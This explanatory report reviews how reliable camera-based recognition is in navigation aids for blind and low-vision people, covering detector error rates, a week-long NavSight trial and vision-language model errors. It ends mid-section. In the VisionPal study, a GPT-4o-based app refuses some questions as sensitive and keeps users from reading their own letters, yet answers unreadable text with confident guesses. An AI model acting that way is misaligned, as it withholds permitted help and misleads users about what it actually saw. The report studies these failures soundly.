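# Reliability of camera-based recognition in navigation aids for blind and low-vision people

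## How blind people find their way, and what camera recognition adds

Camera-based navigation aids are phone apps, smart glasses and guide robots that use computer vision, the automatic interpretation of images, to tell blind and low-vision (BLV) people about their surroundings. About 43 million people worldwide are blind and another 295 million have a moderate to severe vision impairment, according to *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 studies of navigation technology. Most BLV people who travel alone already find their way with a cane or a dog, formal training and a good memory for routes. A camera adds to these methods, so its value depends on what information they don't already provide.

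### Cane, dog and memorised route

A white cane extends the sense of touch by about one step. Instructors still teach the technique that Hoover developed in 1944, which *Multi-Point Laser Detection Device for Ground Hazards in Blind Mobility* describes in detail. The traveller holds the cane centred on the body and swings the tip in an arc as wide as the shoulders. The tip moves to the side opposite the advancing foot, so it probes where the next foot will land. The traveller feels obstacles, holes, kerbs and changes of surface through the tip.

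Electronic sensors have not easily matched the white cane's contact with the ground. In *Blindness and the Reliability of Downwards Sensors to Avoid Obstacles*, participants walked an obstacle course with the EyeCane, a hand-held electronic aid, instead of a white cane. They detected large and high obstacles well but steps, kerbs and holes inconsistently, and the study recommends attaching the device to the cane.

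A cane is poor at detecting obstacles above the ground. For *Watch Your Head, Mind Your Step*, Manduchi and Kurniawan surveyed 307 people in late 2009, some blind and some "legally blind", meaning they had a severe impairment but more than light perception. Thirteen per cent hit their heads on something at least once a month, and 7% fell that often. Most head-level accidents happened outdoors and usually involved tree branches. Of all head-level accidents, 23% had medical consequences. Frequent head-level accidents were twice as common among the legally blind respondents (18%) as among the blind ones (9%), so having some sight does not guarantee safety.

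A guide dog steers its handler around obstacles, stops at changes in elevation, and learns to refuse a command that would lead into danger. The handler has to know the way, according to *What is a Guide Dog?* by the American school Guide Dogs of the Desert. Dogs cannot read signs or traffic lights and do not know destinations, according to *What does a guide dog do?* by the British charity Guide Dogs. A dog should also watch for overhead obstructions, according to the American Kennel Club's *7 things you probably didn't know about guide dogs*. Yet Manduchi and Kurniawan found no significant difference in head-level accidents between dog users and cane users, which suggests that a dog leaves its handler with a good part of the risk of such accidents. The result does not prove that the two aids protect equally well, because the respondents were volunteers, younger and more mobile than most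 people with impaired sight, and they estimated their own accident rates.

Neither aid can name a shop, read a door number or plan a way round a closed pavement. Travellers fill much of this gap with orientation and mobility (O&M) training, which teaches the skills of travelling without sight. *Closing the Gap* (Saha, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2019) describes how an instructor breaks a route into short sections, each ending at a landmark, a lasting feature that the traveller can identify. The traveller works through the landmarks as a checklist and takes a set action at each one, such as following a building's wall until it ends and then turning right.

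Saha and colleagues sort the landmarks blind travellers use into structural ones such as stairs, tactile ones such as a change from carpet to tile, and those recognised by sound, smell or moving air. They asked 22 blind people which kinds would have helped when they recently got lost near a destination, and tactile landmarks were the most preferred. A camera can recognise some of these features from a distance, but it cannot detect the smell of a bakery or the hum of a lift. Travellers act on each landmark, so a wrong identification can send them into the wrong section of the route.

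### Four jobs that products blend

Engineers often sort navigation aids into three groups, described in *MR.NAVI* (2025): electronic travel aids for avoiding obstacles, electronic orientation aids for awareness of the surroundings, and position locators for longer routes. For camera systems, it helps to split orientation aids into those that name objects and those that describe scenes, because the two tasks fail in different ways. The products in the table come from the survey by Zandi and colleagues and from a review by Belli, Barsocchi and colleagues (2026), *Navigation Solutions for Blind and Visually Impaired Persons*.

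| Job | What the user learns | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting obstacles | Something is in the way, and roughly where | BuzzClip (clip-on sonar), .lumen glasses, biped (shoulder harness with cameras) |
| Naming objects and reading text | "Door", "chair", the words on a sign | Seeing AI and Lookout (phone apps), Envision Glasses |
| Describing scenes | An account of the whole view | Seeing AI, Lookout, Envision Glasses |
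| Finding one's position | Where the user is, or which way to go | BlindSquare (phone app), feelSpace belt, Wayband wristband, biped |

*Touvigation* (2026) describes two earlier robots: CaBot, a research robot that leads its user along a route, and WanderGuide, which supports exploration without a map. PathFinder, a suitcase-shaped robot, recognises junctions and reads signs in unfamiliar buildings, according to *Real-Time Assistive Navigation for the Visually Impaired* (2025). Some positioning systems rely on equipment in the building instead of a camera. NavCog, for instance, locates a phone using Bluetooth transmitters.

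Obstacle detection, object recognition, scene description and destination identification need separate names because each provides different information. At a glass door, for example, an ultrasonic sensor may register a surface 80 centimetres ahead without indicating what it is. An object recogniser can label it a door, and a scene description might add that it belongs to a row of shops. To know whether it is the door of the dental practice, the traveller still needs either a readable sign, or a map showing which door belongs to whom and a position accurate enough to tell one door from the next.

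Recognising an object can also help travellers work out where they are. If the camera identifies a lift, and the traveller remembers that the route has only one, at the end of the second corridor, they know their position. The camera is then supplying some of the checks on the orientation and mobility (O&M) checklist. This works only if the camera names the object correctly and the landmark is unique.

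A product that does one job well may not help with another. Seeing AI can read a shop sign without warning the user about the step below it. BlindSquare announces nearby places using satellite positioning, which cannot detect obstacles.

### The last few metres

Satellite positioning brings a traveller near a destination but not to its door. Saha and colleagues call this the last-few-metres wayfinding problem. A sighted person solves it by looking for the door.

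The size of the gap depends on the surroundings. Phones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky and do worse near buildings, bridges and trees, according to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*. Zhong, Wray and colleagues (2026) sent 27 research assistants around a Canadian university campus for *A comparative analysis of positioning errors in 4G and 5G smartphones*. In the open, the median error was 2.0 metres for 5G phones and 3.2 metres for 4G phones. Between buildings, it was 3.4 metres for 5G and 5.0 metres for 4G. Half of the readings were worse than these medians, and the 5G figures are probably better than an ordinary user would get because those phones ran on a private campus network.

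Tracking a pedestrian's position is harder in city centres. Dubiner, Ren and Manduchi (2026), in *Accurate Pedestrian Tracking in Urban Canyons*, recorded an iPhone's position on six routes among the towers of San Francisco, including two in a covered bus station. In such streets, satellite positioning is typically less accurate across the street than along it, because tall buildings on both sides hide the satellites in that direction. Errors across the street are also more harmful, since they can put the walker's estimated position on the opposite pavement, as happened at one point on the first route. Later instructions about whether to cross are then based on the wrong side of the street.

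Phone positioning can be improved. Dubiner and colleagues correctly identified which pavement a walker was on more often by combining the satellite signal with the phone's motion sensors and a map of buildings and roadways. In *Smartphone GNSS Booster*, Suzuki (2026) reached centimetre accuracy by attaching an external antenna to a phone. He notes that without such help, phones are still accurate only to metres.

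Centimetre accuracy would solve only part of the problem, because the map may not contain the door. One respondent to Saha and colleagues' survey had looked for an entrance that opened off a car park instead of the pavement, and then faced a long hall of doors. Even a perfectly positioned phone would have led to the wrong side of that building if it had only a street address. Half of the 22 respondents named finding the right doorway as the hardest part of the last stretch. To get there, 17 had asked sighted people for help and 11 had used their orientation and mobility skills. Two had solved the problem with technology, and two had given up.

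Camera recognition looks promising because it needs neither a precise position nor a detailed map. Software can identify a door from the sign above it if the camera points at the sign and the software reads it correctly. Saha and colleagues built a trial app, Landmark AI, on this idea. Another approach matches the camera's view against a stored three-dimensional map of the place.

### Counting errors

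Recognition fails in two basic ways. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system does not report something that is present. A false detection, or false positive, occurs when the system reports something that is not there or mistakes one thing for another.

Suppose that a walk passes 10 real kerbs. A detector gives 8 kerb reports, and 6 of them are correct, each for a different kerb. It has missed 4 kerbs and made 2 false detections, which gives two error rates:

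- False negative rate = missed kerbs ÷ real kerbs = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%
- False discovery rate = wrong reports ÷ all reports = 2 ÷ 8 = 25%

Technical papers usually report success rates rather than error rates. Recall is the share of real kerbs that the system finds, here 60%, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 75%. A paper can therefore report 75% precision for a system that misses four kerbs in ten.

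If the detector reports a kerb as a ramp, the error counts twice, as a missed kerb and a false detection of a ramp. Hallucination is narrower than false detection and means describing an object or text that isn't in the scene. The term covers a ramp reported on a flat, empty pavement, but not a real kerb given the wrong name.

Lowering one of these two rates tends to raise the other. A detector gives each possible detection a confidence score, and the designer chooses the score above which the app announces it. Suppose the 8 reports, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right. If the app announces only the top three, it makes no false detections but misses 7 of the 10 kerbs. If it announces the top six, it misses only 5 kerbs, but one of the six reports is wrong.

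Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number. Going down the list, the precision at each correct report is 1/1, 2/2, 3/3, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/8. The four kerbs the detector missed count as zero. The sum, 5.38, divided by the 10 real kerbs gives an average precision of about 0.54. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth these precision values. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this score over all the kinds of object in a test. In "mAP@0.5", the 0.5 means that a report counts as correct only if the box the software draws and the true box share at least half of the area they cover together.

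Average precision is a fair way to compare detectors, but the app a traveller uses runs at one confidence threshold, where two detectors with equal average precision can differ widely. The score also doesn't distinguish a missed kerb at a busy road from one in a quiet courtyard.

### Accuracy and dependability

Accuracy is how often a system is right on a set of test cases, usually single images. Dependability is how far a user can count on a safe, correct result over a whole journey. An accurate system can still be hard to depend on, partly because small risks add up over a journey. If a system has a 5% chance of missing each kerb and a route has 20 kerbs, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the misses are independent.

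Recognition errors are rarely independent of one another. A detector that fails at dusk may miss several kerbs in a row on an evening walk and none on a morning walk. However, the camera captures many frames as a person approaches a kerb, which gives the detector repeated chances to find it, and the cane will often find kerbs that the detector misses. The risk over a whole journey can therefore be higher or lower than the error rate on single images suggests, and only tests of whole journeys can show which.

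Recognition also has to be fast enough. Zandi and colleagues describe a smart cane that is 95% accurate indoors but takes 4.82 seconds to produce a result. A user walking slowly, at 0.8 metres per second, covers almost four metres in that time, so a correct warning about a step comes after the user has reached it. None of the studies in their survey specifies what a system guarantees when it fails, although a missed hazard could injure the user.

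### From prototype to everyday use

Research systems have mostly stayed in the laboratory. Belli and colleagues graded 75 journal papers on the Technology Readiness Level scale, which runs from basic research (1) to systems proven in real use (9). They placed 40% at levels 1 to 3, 60% at levels 4 to 6 (prototypes in controlled settings), and none at levels 7 to 9. Only 39% of the studies involved BLV people in the design, and 44% included usability tests, some with blindfolded sighted participants.

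These figures come from a July 2024 search in which Belli and colleagues looked only for journal articles. The search therefore missed later work and conference papers, where accessibility research is often published. Belli and colleagues also graded each system as its paper presented it and did not track its later development, so their evidence doesn't support Zandi and colleagues' description of the 60% as systems that "never advance beyond laboratory prototypes". The count also excluded commercial products such as Seeing AI, Lookout and BlindSquare, which are in everyday use. Zandi and colleagues observe that such products prioritize a mature interface over novel detection methods.

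The newer survey, by Zandi and colleagues, also found little user testing. Of the 22 representative systems it compared, five had reports of tests with confirmed blind or low-vision participants. Those five studies had 82 participants in all, with a median of 12 per study, but 21 of the 82 were sighted people in blindfolds, who lack the habits and skills of an experienced blind traveller. In the longest trial of any of the 22 systems, twelve blind and visually impaired volunteers used obstacle-avoiding glasses in everyday life for seven months. Vozna, Buzzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Tools and applications to assist visually impaired people in navigation and orientation* that most systems target users with no residual vision and only a minority explicitly address low vision.

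## Errors in detecting objects and surfaces

Travellers need to know which objects a detector gets wrong and in what conditions, as well as its overall error rate. *NavSight in the Wild* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this question. The researchers built a phone app for people with low vision, measured its errors on test images, and then had 12 people use it outdoors for a week. Like most obstacle-detecting aids, the app uses a model that recognises only a fixed list of categories.

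### From camera frame to labelled region

NavSight displays the phone's live camera picture and highlights chosen objects with outlines, colour or extra brightness, so that a person with some sight can pick them out. The app first shrinks each frame to the size the model expects. The model then proposes regions that might contain objects and scores how well each one fits a category on its list, such as "kerb" or "bus". The app drops every region that scores below 0.4 and highlights the remaining objects in categories the user has switched on. NavSight uses a segmentation model, which can trace the edge of a pavement because it marks the pixels that belong to each object, whereas many detectors only draw a box around it. The sequence takes 70 milliseconds on an iPhone 13, during which a person walking at 0.8 metres per second moves less than 6 centimetres.

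Errors can enter at each of these steps:

- **The list.** Developers fix the categories when they train the model. If an object has no category, the model either ignores it or gives it the name of something it resembles.
- **The picture.** Poor light, blur and distance leave the model less detail to work with.
- **The score.** An object in an unusual pose may look so unlike the training pictures that it scores below the threshold, even though its category is on the list.
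- **The boundary.** Where one surface blends into another, the model may choose the right name but mark the wrong area.
- **The sequence of frames.** Suppose a kerb scores 0.42, 0.38 and 0.43 in three successive frames. An app that treats each frame separately will mark it, drop it and mark it again.
- **The user's settings.** The app shows nothing for a category that the user has switched off. Two participants added bicycles or pedestrians to their selection only after nearly colliding with them.

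### Objects missing from the list

*Identifying Crucial Objects in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) lists objects that matter to blind and low-vision travellers. Two researchers watched 21 online videos of blind and low-vision people travelling and noted objects that changed the person's course, tripped them, gave useful sounds or textures, or could easily be mistaken for something else. Two blind people, two people with low vision and two sighted experts in non-visual travel then revised the list, which grew to 90 objects.

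Islam and colleagues judged three groups of objects the most important to detect, because missing them can cause injury. The groups are obstructions that a cane is likely to miss (such as barrier posts and foldout signs), overhanging branches, and things that don't belong on a pavement (such as hoses, snow and maintenance vehicles). Only three of the objects in these groups appeared in any of the eight well-known training datasets the researchers checked, which included COCO, a general collection of everyday pictures, and Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes.

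Category lists made for pedestrians have much the same gap. NavSight has 21 categories: kerbs and pavements, nine kinds of obstacle, four kinds of crossing, signal or sign, and six kinds of moving road user. In *ROD-Dataset*, Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) labelled 25 categories, including manholes, stairs and traffic cones, in more than 24,000 pictures. The bench is the only object from the three priority groups on either list. Neither list has a category for overhanging branches, the usual cause of head-level accidents in Manduchi and Kurniawan's survey.

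*A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of seven models on frames from the dataset's videos. The detector YOLOv7 could name only 12 of the dataset's 90 objects. Its reports were 94% correct, but it found just 16% of the objects present. BLIP, an early model that answers questions about pictures, could respond about all 90. It found 83% of the objects present, but two-thirds of its "yes" answers were wrong. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. However, any detector with a fixed list of categories still can't name objects outside that list, however accurate it is on the categories it has.

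Most detection-based aids recognize only a fixed list of objects, typically COCO's 80 categories, according to Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *InSight*. Open-vocabulary detection lets a model look for objects outside such a list. While preparing their app, also called InSight, the researchers watched a blind man nearly fall after walking into an e-scooter that his cane had missed. The app sends camera frames to a server that can detect arbitrary objects, because such models normally need more computing power than a phone has. When the user is offline, a simpler detector runs on the phone. In a trial with 21 visually impaired people, both versions led to more successful journeys than Apple Maps did. But InSight also corrects the user's position, so the trial doesn't show how much the wider range of objects contributed.

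Some missing categories matter less than others. The people Islam and colleagues consulted did not want an app to announce anything within reach of their cane, or vehicles that keep to the road. They trusted the cane more than any app and wanted to detect most things with it.

### Misses and false detections on test images

Wu and colleagues started with YOLO11, a detector trained on COCO's categories. COCO has no category for kerbs, pavements or crosswalks (marked pedestrian crossings), so the original model scored zero on all three. They trained it further on 80% of a set of 20,000 street images from Mapillary Vistas and kept a separate 10% for the final test. Mean average precision at the 0.5 overlap threshold rose from 0.256 to 0.588.

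The average hides large differences between categories, as this selection shows:

| Category | Real objects in the test | Share missed | Share of reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 277 | 79% | 28% |
| Fence | 1,857 | 76% | 34% |
| Sewer drain | 99 | 70% | 40% |
| Bench | 47 | 68% | 46% |
| Rail track | 89 | 67% | 38% |
| Pavement | 2,615 | 52% | 31% |
| Pedestrian light | 124 | 52% | 34% |
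| Bicycle | 195 | 49% | 29% |
| Kerb | 2,766 | 47% | 24% |
| Pole | 4,579 | 41% | 23% |
| Pedestrian | 1,315 | 25% | 24% |
| Car | 6,022 | 17% | 16% |
| Traffic cone | 41 | 15% | 39% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the objects look. Cars and pedestrians have clear outlines, while the edges of pavements and crosswalks are hard to define, and benches and drains come in many designs. Rarity alone cannot explain the pattern, because the model missed fences three times as often as pedestrians even though the test pictures contained more fences.

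The crosswalk figure may count some marks that a user would have found useful as misses, but these cannot account for most of the misses. If a mark overlaps the real crosswalk by less than half, the test counts both a miss and a false detection. The published rates imply that the model made about 81 crosswalk reports, of which 58 were correct and 23 were wrong. Even if all 23 wrong reports were badly drawn marks, each on a different real crosswalk, about 196 of the 277 crosswalks had no crosswalk mark at all.

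Results on the ROD pictures look far better. Zandi, Azami and colleagues trained six small detectors, which found between 87% and 89% of objects overall and missed only about one crosswalk in five. Several differences between the tests favour the ROD detectors:

- The ROD detectors reported anything scoring above 0.25, a looser threshold than NavSight's 0.4, which reduces misses.
- The ROD test pictures contain about 1.5 labelled objects each, mostly close to the camera, while NavSight's contain about 11, many of them probably small and distant.
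- Most of the ROD test pictures come from the same public collections as the training pictures, so the test says little about streets in a new city.

Controlled conditions also make detection easier. In *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026), a cane-mounted camera missed 9% of people indoors under steady lighting, while NavSight's model missed 25% of pedestrians in street scenes. In their survey of navigation aids, Zandi and colleagues conclude that accuracies reported by different studies cannot be compared and that the field has no public leaderboard. The ROD and NavSight results therefore do not show which system would serve a traveller better.

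The choice of score can also change which model looks best. Of the six ROD detectors, YOLOv9t had the highest mean average precision, but YOLO12n missed the fewest objects. The ROD paper argues that developers should choose by misses, because a false detection causes an unnecessary alert while a miss leaves an obstacle for the user to walk into. It also counts a badly placed box as a success in a warning system, because the user still gets the warning. For example, the edges of a manhole cover are hard to locate against the road, but a roughly placed box is enough to warn someone. The experience of NavSight's users makes it less clear whether the same reasoning holds for pavements.

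### Photographs taken by blind people

The test pictures above also differ from many of the pictures that blind people take. According to *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), developers usually train recognition systems on sighted people's photographs, often from social media, while blind people's photographs are more often poorly framed, blurred, badly lit or taken from unusual angles. An early test, in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), used VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took to ask questions about them. The question-answering models of the time had an accuracy of about 0.14, where 1 is perfect.

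Models were much stronger by 2023, but they were still less accurate on pictures taken by blind and low-vision (BLV) people. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and forms part of many other systems. They used VizWiz and ORBIT, a collection of videos in which 67 BLV people filmed their belongings. CLIP's accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on these pictures than on pictures from the web. Bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points on ORBIT and 8 on VizWiz, and blur lowered it by 11 points on ORBIT and 1 on VizWiz. These losses add up when a picture has several faults.

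Accuracy also depended on the type of object. In ORBIT's plain scenes, CLIP recognised 59% of ordinary objects but only 42% of objects that assist blind and low-vision people, such as guide canes and Braille devices. In cluttered scenes, it recognised 51% and 26% respectively. Giving CLIP five example pictures of each object almost closed the gap in plain scenes (88% and 86%) but not in cluttered ones (69% and 55%). OWL-ViT, a detector built on CLIP, also performed worse on assistive objects. In a small test with nine frames of each object, it correctly detected six of ten ordinary objects in all nine frames, but only three of ten assistive ones.

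*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), the most recent measurement, tested how well four models described 1,859 photographs of packaged household products from VizWiz. A description counted as correct only if it got the details right, including the brand and variety.

| Model | No faults in the photograph | One fault | Several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
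| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

Blur and rotation together were especially damaging, reducing GPT-4.1's accuracy to 57%. Garg and colleagues kept only photographs in which people could identify the product, so the models failed on images that contained the necessary information. Newer models may do better.

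These faults also occur in navigation. A phone held by someone walking will often be tilted or moving, and the smart cane's camera also missed objects during rapid movement. The percentages do not apply to navigation, however, because groceries held in front of a camera are very different from a street.

### A week with NavSight

To find out how recognition errors affect people outdoors, Wu and colleagues recruited 12 iPhone owners with low vision, aged 25 to 88, five of them legally blind. They asked each person to use NavSight for at least two hours over at least four days, complete a daily survey and take screenshots. Participants used the app on five to twelve days, in sessions averaging about nine minutes, and then discussed their experience in an interview. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record the camera feed, so the study shows which errors people noticed and how they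 responded, but not how often the app was wrong.

Eight of the 12 participants gave the app median ratings of at least 3 out of 5 for both helpfulness and safety, and nobody reported a fall or injury while using it. All 12 used it to find walkable paths and stay on them. One woman believed that without the app she would have missed a car turning into a driveway right in front of her. However, five participants said the app did not recognise objects far enough away, and two of them could already see as far as the app could detect objects. On a rural trail, where the app marked neither the gravel path nor the rocks and trees beside it, one participant felt "very insecure".

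Participants described four types of recognition error. Seven saw inaccurate boundaries, such as "squiggly" pavement outlines that changed shape. Five saw marks flicker as the app recognised an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Five saw the app mark objects that were not on its list, such as a wheel stop in a car park that it treated as a kerb. Three noticed that the app missed objects in unusual positions, including traffic cones and bicycles lying on their sides, and a bicycle approaching head-on.

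Surfaces caused the most trouble for NavSight, as in the tests. In rain, the app mistook reflections in puddles for pavement and missed a kerb darkened by water. Under trees, it marked bright patches of grass as pavement and missed kerbs in shadow. The crosswalks in the training pictures had white markings on concrete or asphalt. The app recognised only part of a red-brick crosswalk and missed one with yellow stripes.

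Some of these conditions are also hard for people with low vision. One participant relied on NavSight in rain because wet kerbs and pavements looked alike to her, but the app was also most likely to confuse them then. Ten participants had trouble seeing the screen in bright sun, and three stopped using the app when the sun was too bright.

All 12 participants noticed errors by comparing the marks with what they could see, which someone with no useful sight cannot do. Five developed explanations and changed how they used the app. One found that marks flickered when she walked and were steadier when she held the phone still, which is consistent with how movement affects camera images. Two switched off some categories, believing the app recognised objects better when it had fewer to find. Another thought it became more accurate after she replaced solid colour with outlines. The last two explanations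 are probably wrong. According to Wu and colleagues, the model detects objects before the app applies the chosen effects, so these settings should not change what it recognises. Outlines may simply have left more of the scene visible.

Two participants could not explain the app's errors and trusted it less as a result. One saw it mark a drink bottle as a pole while missing a nearby bench. The other noticed that it marked some stair handrails as fences but not others. "It lessens the faith you have," she said. Both errors are typical of a detector that scores each region by its appearance, but they seem arbitrary to someone who expects it to apply a rule consistently.

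Eight participants also felt that using the app divided their attention between the screen and the street. "When I'm watching the phone, I'm not watching where my feet are going," one said. Another found NavSight not at all distracting when standing still, somewhat distracting when walking and very distracting when crossing a road. The phone occupied a hand that five participants needed for a cane, a handrail, shopping or balance.

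Some people adapted to the app. Distraction ratings fell during the week for five participants, and one man never walked with the app open. He stopped to scan with it, closed it, and then walked using his own sight, opening it 28 times in one 36-minute session. This reduces the harm from misses, because looking at the screen while walking makes a user less likely to see a hazard the app has missed.

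### Errors that help and errors that hide

Counting errors is not enough to judge a navigation aid, because a wrong label can still help the user. In an indoor shopping mall, NavSight wrongly marked the aisles between shelves as pavement. The participant correctly took this to mean that she could walk there, and she used the marks to find her way between the shelves. She rated the app somewhat helpful and very safe that day. She was also fortunate, since Wu and colleagues had not designed NavSight for indoor use, and a model that mistakes floors for pavement might also mark a floor that ends in a staircase.

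Two participants reported the other mistake outdoors, where the app sometimes marked a step as part of the pavement. The colour ran smoothly across both surfaces and hid the change in height. The label was right for most of the marked area, but a user would wrongly take it to mean that the ground ahead was level.

A standard test would count the harmless mistake, the aisle, as a false detection, but could easily overlook the dangerous one, marking a step as pavement. NavSight has no category for steps, so failing to report one does not count as a miss. The pavement mark could also count as correct. If the real pavement fills 100,000 pixels of the picture and the mark covers all of it plus 10,000 pixels of step, the overlap is 100,000 ÷ 110,000, or 91%, far above the 50% that the test requires.

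Choosing the detector with the fewest misses makes sense for obstacles, but not for surfaces such as pavements and crosswalks. A false alarm about a bench briefly delays the user, while a missed bench can cause an injury. The labels "pavement" and "crosswalk" indicate where it is safe to walk, so a false report can lead someone into danger, while a miss mostly withholds help. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more crosswalks will probably also mark more places where there is none. Accurate boundaries also matter more for these categories, because a marked area that extends slightly too far can include a kerb or a step.

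Five participants found false detections occasionally helpful, because an object that the app misnamed could still be a hazard. Participants worried about errors that hid a hazard. Three used gaps in the app's marking of the pavement, which sometimes revealed cracks or metal cords that the app could not name. Wu and colleagues consider this unreliable because the marking is unstable and a gap may not indicate anything. They recommend that developers evaluate navigation aids mainly on safety-critical categories and on errors that hide hazards, including incorrect boundaries that make a hazard look walkable.

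The evidence that such errors are dangerous comes from users' judgement, not recorded injuries, and a week with 12 people is too short to show how often anyone would be hurt. Other aids also limit the harm. Six participants carried a cane, which could find a step under a misleading mark, and a cane user may lose little when an app misses a fire hydrant. The harm from a detector's errors therefore depends on how often they occur, what they conceal, and whether the cane or the user's remaining sight reveals it in time.

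## Errors in descriptions by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text and replies in ordinary sentences. It has no fixed list of categories, so it can mention an overhanging branch or a foldout sign that most detectors cannot name. Users can also ask it things a detector does not cover, such as whether a seat is free or what the notice by the lift says. But it can produce a fluent, detailed answer that the image does not support.

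### From picture to sentence

A vision-language model converts the picture into a series of numbers that represent its contents. It then generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each to be a likely continuation given the picture, the question and the words so far. Its sentences normally come without the scores that a detector gives its labels, which an app could use to drop doubtful ones. Nothing forces each phrase to match something in view, so when the picture is unclear, the model can describe things that usually appear in such places but are not there.

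A vision-language model may guess at text it cannot read, and the user hears the same confident sentence whether the model read the word or guessed it. Suppose a user asks what the sign above a glass door says, and the sign is too far away to read. A text reader with a sensible confidence threshold would return nothing. A vision-language model has learned from many pictures of glass doors marked "Entrance", so it may well give that answer, and the answer may even be right.

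Most models also pick each word partly at random, so the same question about the same picture can get different answers. A single trial is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a model is.

### Misreading, misidentification, hallucination and wrong position

A vision-language model can make several kinds of error when it describes a hotel corridor with room 214 on the left, a linen trolley on the right and a lift at the far end. If it reports room 274, it has misread the number. If it calls the trolley a table, it has misidentified an object. If it mentions a staircase beside the lift, where there is only wall, it has hallucinated. If it puts the trolley on the left, it has named the object correctly but given the wrong spatial relation. Wrong positions matter most to someone who is walking, because the person uses them to decide which way to step.

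A description can contain only true statements and still fail because it leaves out an obstacle, such as a trolley. This is a miss, just as it would be in object detection, but researchers who check only whether each sentence is true will not count it.

Misreading and invention are hard to tell apart when a model describes text. If it gives a plausible but wrong name for a distant shop sign, it may have misread the sign or invented the name. *WanderGuide* (Kuribayashi, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) counted such a case as misreading if similar text was present and as an invention if not. Other researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applied it to any statement without matching visual evidence, including a misread seat number. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready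 to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) also included repeated content and steps in the wrong order. Hallucination rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared without checking what each study counted.

### Descriptions and answers to questions

WanderGuide is a suitcase-shaped robot that leads a blind person around a building without a stored map. As it moves, it sends pictures from its four cameras to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and reads out a description every few seconds. The user can also pause the robot and ask questions. Five blind people explored a Tokyo science museum with it after closing time. When the researchers compared the model's output with the saved pictures, they found at least one error in 28.6% of the automatic descriptions and in 60.3% of the answers to questions.

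| Error | Automatic descriptions (164) | Answers to questions (53) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread text | 31 (19%) | 9 (17%) |
| Misidentified object | 6 (4%) | 6 (11%) |
| Object or text that was not there | 11 (7%) | 15 (28%) |
| Misunderstood the user | – | 5 (9%) |
| User asked about something that was not there | – | 1 (2%) |
| At least one error | 47 | 32 |

Some outputs contained several kinds of error, so the rows add up to more than the totals. The paper's text mistakenly gives the rate of inventions in automatic descriptions as 0.07%, but 11 out of 164 is 6.7%. Using the correct rate, inventions were about four times as common in answers as in descriptions, while misreading was equally common in both.

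Kuribayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to users' requests for more detail, which led the model to attempt more complex replies and make more mistakes, especially inventions. This is consistent with how the model works. An automatic description can omit a panel's title if it is illegible, but when a user asks for the title, the model tends to supply words anyway. The explanation is also consistent with what participants asked for, since 41 of their 62 requests for information, excluding commands to the robot, concerned a specific object.

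The explanation is plausible but untested, because the participants chose their own questions. They probably asked most about things the descriptions had left vague, in some cases because the camera had not captured them clearly. Researchers would need to request more and less detail about the same pictures to separate the effect of asking from the difficulty of the subject. Misunderstood requests explain only a small part of the gap. Even without the six errors in the last two categories, at least 26 of the 53 answers (49%) contained an error about the scene itself.

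The error count is an uncertain guide to safety. Many errors were partial, such as calling a tall table a reception desk, and would have done little harm. But the researchers had no category for wrong positions, so their totals may leave out the errors that matter most for walking.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found a similar gap between the accuracy of descriptions and that of answers in everyday life. Between October and December 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using VisionPal, an app that the researchers modelled on Seeing AI. The app used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to describe each photograph in one sentence and then answer follow-up questions. About 92% of the descriptions contained no false statement. But of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, the model answered only 56.6% correctly and in full. It gave a wholly or partly false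 answer to 22.2% and declined to answer 10.8%.

The descriptions were much more accurate than WanderGuide's, although both systems used GPT-4o. Short sentences contain fewer details to get wrong, and people usually aim a phone at something close, whereas WanderGuide produced up to four sentences about a whole room while moving.

The model was weakest on text, giving false information in response to 34.6% of the 156 questions about text and graphics. The error was often in a small detail, such as a cooking time, an address or a medicine dose given as 100 milligrams instead of 200. The model declined another 28 of these questions, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it gave confident-sounding answers instead of declining. Refusals therefore did little to protect users from guesses, and they sometimes kept people from reading their own letters.

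Most of these conversations were not about navigation. Two-thirds of the entries came from homes, about 10% came from transport settings, and only 2.5% were aimed at finding a way through a space. The researchers had also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Still, some errors affected travel. For example, one participant received the wrong seat number on an aeroplane, which caused confusion during boarding. About a third of the questions about where something was got a wrong or partly wrong answer, which is a high rate, but there were only 21 such questions.

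### Left and right, near and far

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, tested spatial judgement by showing six models from 2023 and 2024 photographs of two chairs and asking which chair was closer. They asked about each picture 100 times to measure consistency, and mirrored two of the pictures. Mirroring swaps left and right but leaves the distances unchanged, so a model that judges distance reliably should do equally well on both versions.

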